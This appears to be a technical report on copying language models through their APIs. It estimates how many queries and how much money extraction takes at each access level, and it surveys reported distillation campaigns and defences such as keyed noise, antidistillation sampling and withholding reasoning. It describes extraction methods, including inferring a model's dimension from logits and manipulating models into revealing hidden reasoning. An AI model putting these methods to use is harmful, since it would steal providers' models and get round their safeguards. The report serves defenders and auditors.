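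Giving the student the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement in these experiments. This may not hold for language models, where teacher and student may start from the same pre-trained model. Fine-tuning changes a model less than training from scratch does, so the student may start close enough to the teacher for the shared weights to affect agreement.

Adding artificial images did not solve the problem for Stanton and colleagues. It raised the student's agreement with the teacher on new images but lowered it on the training images, because the student had more to match. Agreement on new images exceeded 99% in an easier task, where the student copied a small network that recognized handwritten digits. Whether optimization is a serious obstacle therefore depends on the task and the network.

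Later work has qualified these results but not overturned them. Stanton and colleagues had found that students closer to the teacher were not always more accurate. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the amount of data and found a strong positive correlation between student-teacher agreement and the accuracy gained from distillation, though agreement was always below 100%.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, are more sceptical. They trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text, including control students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. These controls often improved the most in accuracy and loss, so a student can benefit from softer targets without learning anything specific to its teacher. Real teachers sometimes made students more like them, but often only slightly.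 Where the effect was substantial, it tended to increase agreement on the teacher's mistakes more than on its correct answers, which a copier can easily miss by looking only at accuracy.

### Finding the cause of a gap

When a student falls short of its teacher, the copier should first check whether the student matches the teacher on the student's training records. If it doesn't, more queries may not help. If it does, the copier should test the student on new text of the same kind, then on answers the student writes itself.

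| Likely cause | Signs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The student fits everything the API reveals, but the error levels off near the hidden probability or falls only after many repeated draws. | Keep the prompts, student and training method fixed and reveal more of the distribution. |
| Prompt coverage | The student matches the teacher on new text like its training data, but not inside solutions or late in long answers. | Add teacher outputs at the positions where the student goes wrong. |
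| Student capacity | The student can't fit its training records even with full distributions, and larger students fit them better. | Change only the student's size. |
| Optimization | The student can't fit its training records, although a network of its size could. | Train for longer, change the starting weights, or try copying a teacher with the same architecture. |

In on-policy training, comparing the teacher's and student's most likely tokens gives an early warning of a failing run. In Li and colleagues' successful runs, the overlap between the two models' top 16 tokens rose from about 72% to over 91%. In the failed run, the overlap hardly changed and the gradients stayed small. These signs show that the student isn't learning from the scores, but they aren't enough to tell whether the cause is a poorly matched teacher or a problem with optimization.

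Agreement also needs a baseline, because two good models often give the same answer even when neither copied the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student on an independent teacher and compared it with the first teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did.

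## Turn the rates into a decision about an API

A provider can use the rates to decide what its API should return, and an auditor can use them to judge an API that already exists. Both need to know roughly how many queries a copy takes and what those queries cost. The estimate has six steps:

1. List everything the API returns and everything the customer can control.
2. Assign each output to an access level.
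3. Decide which error matters, and on which prompts.
4. Choose a size for the model: S and A if the prompts form a limited list, or the number of free weights d if the copier knows the features.
5. Compute the number of queries from the upper bound for that access level.
6. Compare the result with the price of a query and with the traffic the provider sees.

The arithmetic is easy. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the error and the size.

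### What an API gives away

In September 2026, OpenAI's reference page for its Responses API, *Create a model response*, described an API that returns sampled text. On request, the API also returns the log-probability of each token in the answer and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at that position. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the API returns those tokens only in encrypted form. A customer can send them back to continue a conversation but can't read them.

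| Output | Access level |
|---|---|
| Text | Sampled-token |
| Log-probability of each token in the answer | Sampled-probability |
| List of the 20 most likely tokens | Top-K, with K = 20 |
| Encrypted reasoning | None, as long as the encryption holds |

An optional field in shared documentation may not work with every model, so an auditor should send a test request to each one.

The same output can belong to different levels in different products. If a customer uses the API to sort messages into 15 categories, each with its own token, a top-20 list is practically the full distribution. On open-ended text, a top-20 list can omit a substantial share of the probability, which averaged 0.176 for the small Qwen3 teacher.

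Hidden reasoning also changes what a log-probability means. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to "approve" in 60% of runs and "reject" in the other 40%, and the API always returns a probability of 0.99 for the chosen word. That number is the word's probability given the reasoning in that run, so the copier can estimate the 60% only by repeating the request and counting the answers. For such a model, log-probabilities add very little information to the sampled answers, and the error falls at the slow rate.

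The customer's controls also belong on the list, including control over the context, the temperature setting and any function that scores text the customer supplies. OpenAI's API, for example, accepts messages labelled as the assistant's, which the model processes as its own earlier replies. A customer can therefore choose more of the context than the latest question, which brings the estimate closer to the case of a copier who picks its prompts.

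### Choose the error and the size

Average TV is a reasonable error measure for a classifier, but the provider should average over the prompts it most wants to protect. Wang, Yang and Ding point out that an attacker may care about one region of inputs while the defender scores the whole range. A defence can then score well on the defender's measure even though the attacker has copied the region it wanted. Suppose 50 of the running example's 1,000 prompts are the valuable part of the service. With full-distribution access, about 370 queries to those 50 prompts are enough for an average TV of 0.05 on them, compared with 7,400 for the whole service. If all prompts are equally common, the student could still have an average TV of more than 0.9 over the full list.

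The mathematics experiments showed that TV per token is a poor guide to the skill of a model that writes text, so the provider should pick a test of the skill itself.

The size should reflect what the copier could plausibly know. For a limited list of prompts, S and A are the obvious choice, and a provider can improve on A by computing the effective number of tokens, A′, from its own model's probabilities. In the running example, if A′ is 5.8 at every prompt instead of 50, about 1.9 million sampled tokens are enough, down from 8.2 million.

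If the product is a public model with a new output layer, the copier can run the public part itself, so d is the better choice. Neither S nor d works for open-ended text. A provider who enters a huge S anyway will overestimate the number of queries a copier needs, and the API will look much safer than it is. For open-ended text, the only useful estimate comes from training student models and testing them.

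### A worked estimate

The running example has 1,000 prompts, 50 possible tokens and a target TV of 0.05. For illustration, the API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and a prompt has 100 tokens. These are round figures, and all costs below scale with them. A query costs $0.00021, about 95% of it for the prompt. The last column is based on a limit of 50,000 queries a day.

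| Access level | Queries that are enough | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-token | 8.2 million | $1,700 | 165 days |
| Sampled-probability | 368,000 | $77 | 7 days |
| Full-distribution | 7,400 | $1.55 | 3.5 hours |

The access level changes the cost a thousandfold, but even $1,700 will hardly deter a copier if the model was expensive to train. For a service this small, withholding probabilities mainly gives the provider more time to notice the traffic, several months instead of a week.

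A provider could also charge more for queries that return a probability. Such a query would have to cost about 22 times as much as a plain one, or $0.0047, to cancel the copier's saving. Honest customers who need the probabilities would pay the same surcharge.

Now suppose that the service accepts any text and is a public model with a new output layer. The layer turns 1,024 internal numbers into scores for 50 tokens, so it has 1,024 × 49 = 50,176 free weights. With sampled tokens, the formula ½√(d/n) gives 5 million queries, which cost about $1,050. If the API returns exact probabilities, the copier needs about 50,000 queries ($11) with the sampled token's probability, or 1,024 queries ($0.22) with the full distribution. Although the number of possible inputs is unlimited, this service is cheaper to copy than the table of 1,000 prompts because the copier knows much more about it.

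### Compare the count with real traffic

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three competing Chinese laboratories had collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, software tool use and agentic reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps.

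These campaigns appear to have used sampled-token access, the least informative of the three levels. Anthropic reports that they collected Claude's responses, its written-out reasoning and the grades it gave to other answers, and mentions no probabilities. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, also defines distillation in this context as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another.

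Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which needn't look unusual. At that average, about 550 accounts could collect the 368,000 queries from the worked estimate, and 11 could collect the 7,400. A provider therefore has to add up traffic across accounts that seem to belong together before comparing it with a computed query count. Anthropic says it looks for coordinated activity, and that signs of distillation include large volumes concentrated in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts. That concentration is also consistent with the rates, because a narrower range of prompts takes fewer queries to cover.

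The reported volumes then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic now named seven laboratories, and one campaign accounted for 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a campaign against OpenAI's models that began in early July and aimed to extract the reasoning that the API encrypts. The operators manipulated the models into revealing this reasoning without breaking the encryption.

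These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, and they count what each company judged to be distillation. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, with support from other companies in some cases. An exchange also differs from a query in the theory, because one exchange can contain thousands of tokens.

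### What a bound can certify

The upper bounds cover every model of the chosen size, however it was built, so a provider can rely on them as a warning. If the running example's provider returns the sampled token's probability, a copier can get an average TV of 0.05 for about $77.

A lower bound can't give the opposite assurance, because it describes only the hardest model of that size to copy. In the running example, copying the hardest model takes about 3.1 million sampled tokens, while copying one that always gives its most likely token a probability of at least 0.99 takes about 12,300. Both models have the same S and A, so the same lower bound applies to both. An auditor who certified the second model based on its size would overstate the number of tokens needed to copy it by a factor of about 250.

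The worst-case formula can be badly misleading as a measure of safety. Suppose the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February figures averaged 1,000 output tokens, or 16 billion in all, which would cost $160,000 at the assumed price. By that formula, with a vocabulary the size of Qwen3's, 16 billion sampled tokens are enough to learn the distributions after only about 1,650 partial texts. But students trained on a teacher's written answers can learn a great deal from far less data, so a provider who relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that the campaigns were a waste of money.

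A large upper bound doesn't show that an API is safe either, because it describes how many outputs one method needs, and a better method may need far fewer. Only a small upper bound is conclusive, because it shows that a copier can succeed with few outputs.

Even that warning assumes that the student fits its records, which neural networks sometimes fail to do, and that the teacher stays the same while the copier collects answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so its records came from two teachers. Problems like these can mean the copier needs more queries than the computed number.

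The provider can test how easily its own model can be copied by training several kinds of student on increasing numbers of the model's answers and plotting the results. In the experiment where 2,000 written solutions recovered 96% of a mathematical skill, the solutions would cost about $4 at the assumed output price if each were 200 tokens long. Such a test can prove that copying is cheap, but if all the students do badly, the provider has learned only that those methods failed.

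### Noise in the probabilities

A provider that wants to keep returning probabilities can make them less accurate to hinder copying, most simply by adding fresh random noise to every answer. If the noise in a log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, an honest customer who asks once gets an error of about 0.1. A copier can reduce that error to about 0.01 by averaging 100 answers to the same prompt, so this defence hurts honest customers more than copiers.

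Wang, Yang and Ding similarly find, in a general framework, that an attacker can still reconstruct a model easily when the defence adds independent noise. They compare only defences with the same utility loss, which is the average difference between the original answers and the ones an honest user receives. Otherwise, returning pure noise would rank as the best defence.

Noise that depends on the queries can slow an attacker more than independent noise. An attacker might predict the answer to a new input by averaging the answers to the most similar inputs it has seen. For a function of d variables that can't change too abruptly, the squared error after n queries then falls as n^(−2/(d+2)) under independent noise. If the noise is correlated over a long range of queries, averaging removes much less of it, and the error falls only as n^(−γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the correlation.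 With one variable, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many queries under independent noise and 10 billion times as many under correlated noise with γ = 0.1.

The framework also includes a defence for polynomial models called Order Disguise. Without a defence, an attacker can recover such a model exactly from a finite number of answers. With Order Disguise, the attacker that Wang, Yang and Ding consider can't even get a close approximation. The defence exploits how that attacker learns, so it won't necessarily work against others.

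Wang, Yang and Ding measure protection by the privacy level, which is also a minimax quantity. It is a lower bound on the attacker's error only for the hardest functions in the class, although they write that a defender can expect the error to be at least this large.

Any perturbation that treats all customers alike is also limited in how much it can hurt a copier. If it moves the answers an average TV distance of 0.02 from the original model's, a copier that reproduces the perturbed answers perfectly is also only 0.02 away. On prompts the copier has already learned, the defence hurts it no more than it hurts an honest user. Query-dependent noise can do additional harm only where the copier has to generalize to prompts it hasn't seen.

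### Noise that hides the model's dimensions

Some defences protect facts about the model's construction instead of its behaviour. A copier who collects the full logits for many prompts can work out the model's internal dimension, which is how many internal numbers it computes each set of logits from, because this equals the rank of the table of logits. Carlini and colleagues used this to find the internal dimensions of commercial models and then recover the output layer. Providers have since removed the API features that made the attack possible on major models.

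*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) looks for noise that would hide the dimension even if an API returned logits. They generate the noise from a secret key and the model's internal numbers, so the same prompt always gets the same noise and averaging repeated answers doesn't remove it. In their tests, independent noise began to fail after about 40 repeats, while the prompt-dependent noise still worked beyond 50.

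Adding more noise did not always protect the model better. When Boyle and colleagues multiplied the logits by large random factors, the output became much worse, but the model's dimension remained visible. Their preferred method applies an order-preserving function to the logits, then adds the keyed noise. With normally distributed noise, this method withstood all the attacks they considered, and they report that output quality stayed high.

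Honest users still receive answers from a slightly different model. In the cat example, lowering the logit of "mat" by 0.5 and raising that of "sofa" by 0.5 makes the two equally likely, at 0.43 each. These changes are small for logits, but they produce a distribution at a TV of 0.21 from the original. The method is meant to hide the dimension, so a provider shouldn't expect it to prevent a student from learning the model's behaviour.

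Secret noise can guarantee that a copier would need many queries to learn the noise itself, but the copier doesn't need to learn it, because a student without the noise would be closer to the original model. To get this guarantee, a provider would shift its probabilities according to secret random signs. Its model would then have the same kind of hidden pattern as Zhao and Zhu's hard teachers for sampled tokens, whose signs are also chosen at random.

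### Text that teaches badly

A provider whose API returns only text can alter that text to make it less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to do this by changing how the teacher's tokens are chosen, while the teacher can still solve problems. On two sets of mathematics problems, students trained on the altered reasoning did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary samples from an equally accurate teacher.

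According to a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the defence lowered a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45% when the teacher's accuracy was 80%. Most of the reasoning looked normal, but fragments of computer code appeared in problems about schoolchildren and their money. The speaker expected that a determined copier could get around the defence.

Comparing defences at equal teacher accuracy is fairer than comparing student accuracy alone, but it misses some of the harm to customers. A customer who reads the reasoning to check it, or shows it to pupils, would care about the stray code even if the final answer was right. A defence that spoils one training method may also do little against another, so a fair comparison would let the copier adapt and would report the best student it could train. A drop from 62% to 45% shows the defence's effect on a student trained on the text as it comes,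 but is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against a copier who knows about it.

### Withhold the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have put much of their recent effort into protecting the reasoning text. In the theory, this mostly changes which prompts the copier sees, because a copier who receives only the final answer has no records for the steps before it.

A model's full reasoning is valuable to a copier, although summaries of it are valuable too. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 (Xu) on Anthropic's defences, gives the company's own measurements. A student trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell what share of the skill the summaries passed on. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*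 (November 2026), OpenAI also argues for protecting the exact reasoning. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found students trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than students trained on summaries.

Anthropic and OpenAI measure success differently. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers collect around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as referring specifically to reasoning tokens. OpenAI measures how often attempts to extract reasoning succeed in an internal test. O'Shei reports that this rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

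Neither figure measures how good the resulting copies are. Losing 90 to 99% of the data multiplies the error by about 3 to 10 at the sampled-token rate, and would multiply it by 10 to 100 at the faster rates. Text-only copying is less sensitive to the amount of data, so a copier who started with far more text than it needed might hardly notice the loss. OpenAI's success rate also doesn't show how much leaks in total, because that depends partly on how many attempts the company lets through before it closes the accounts.

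These defences also affect honest users. Xu reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still be almost 1,000 in every million. Since September 24, 2026, the company has charged for requests that such safeguards block, even by mistake. New customers can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation with some models, and some developers have had to change their software. Anthropic has also given up revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, which amounts to $10 million per trillion at the assumed output price.

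O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents. Reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it's often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and without it a customer may notice only after the damage is done. Withholding log-probabilities also makes monitoring harder. Customers use them to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model, and Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking from generated text instead costs about a thousand times as much.
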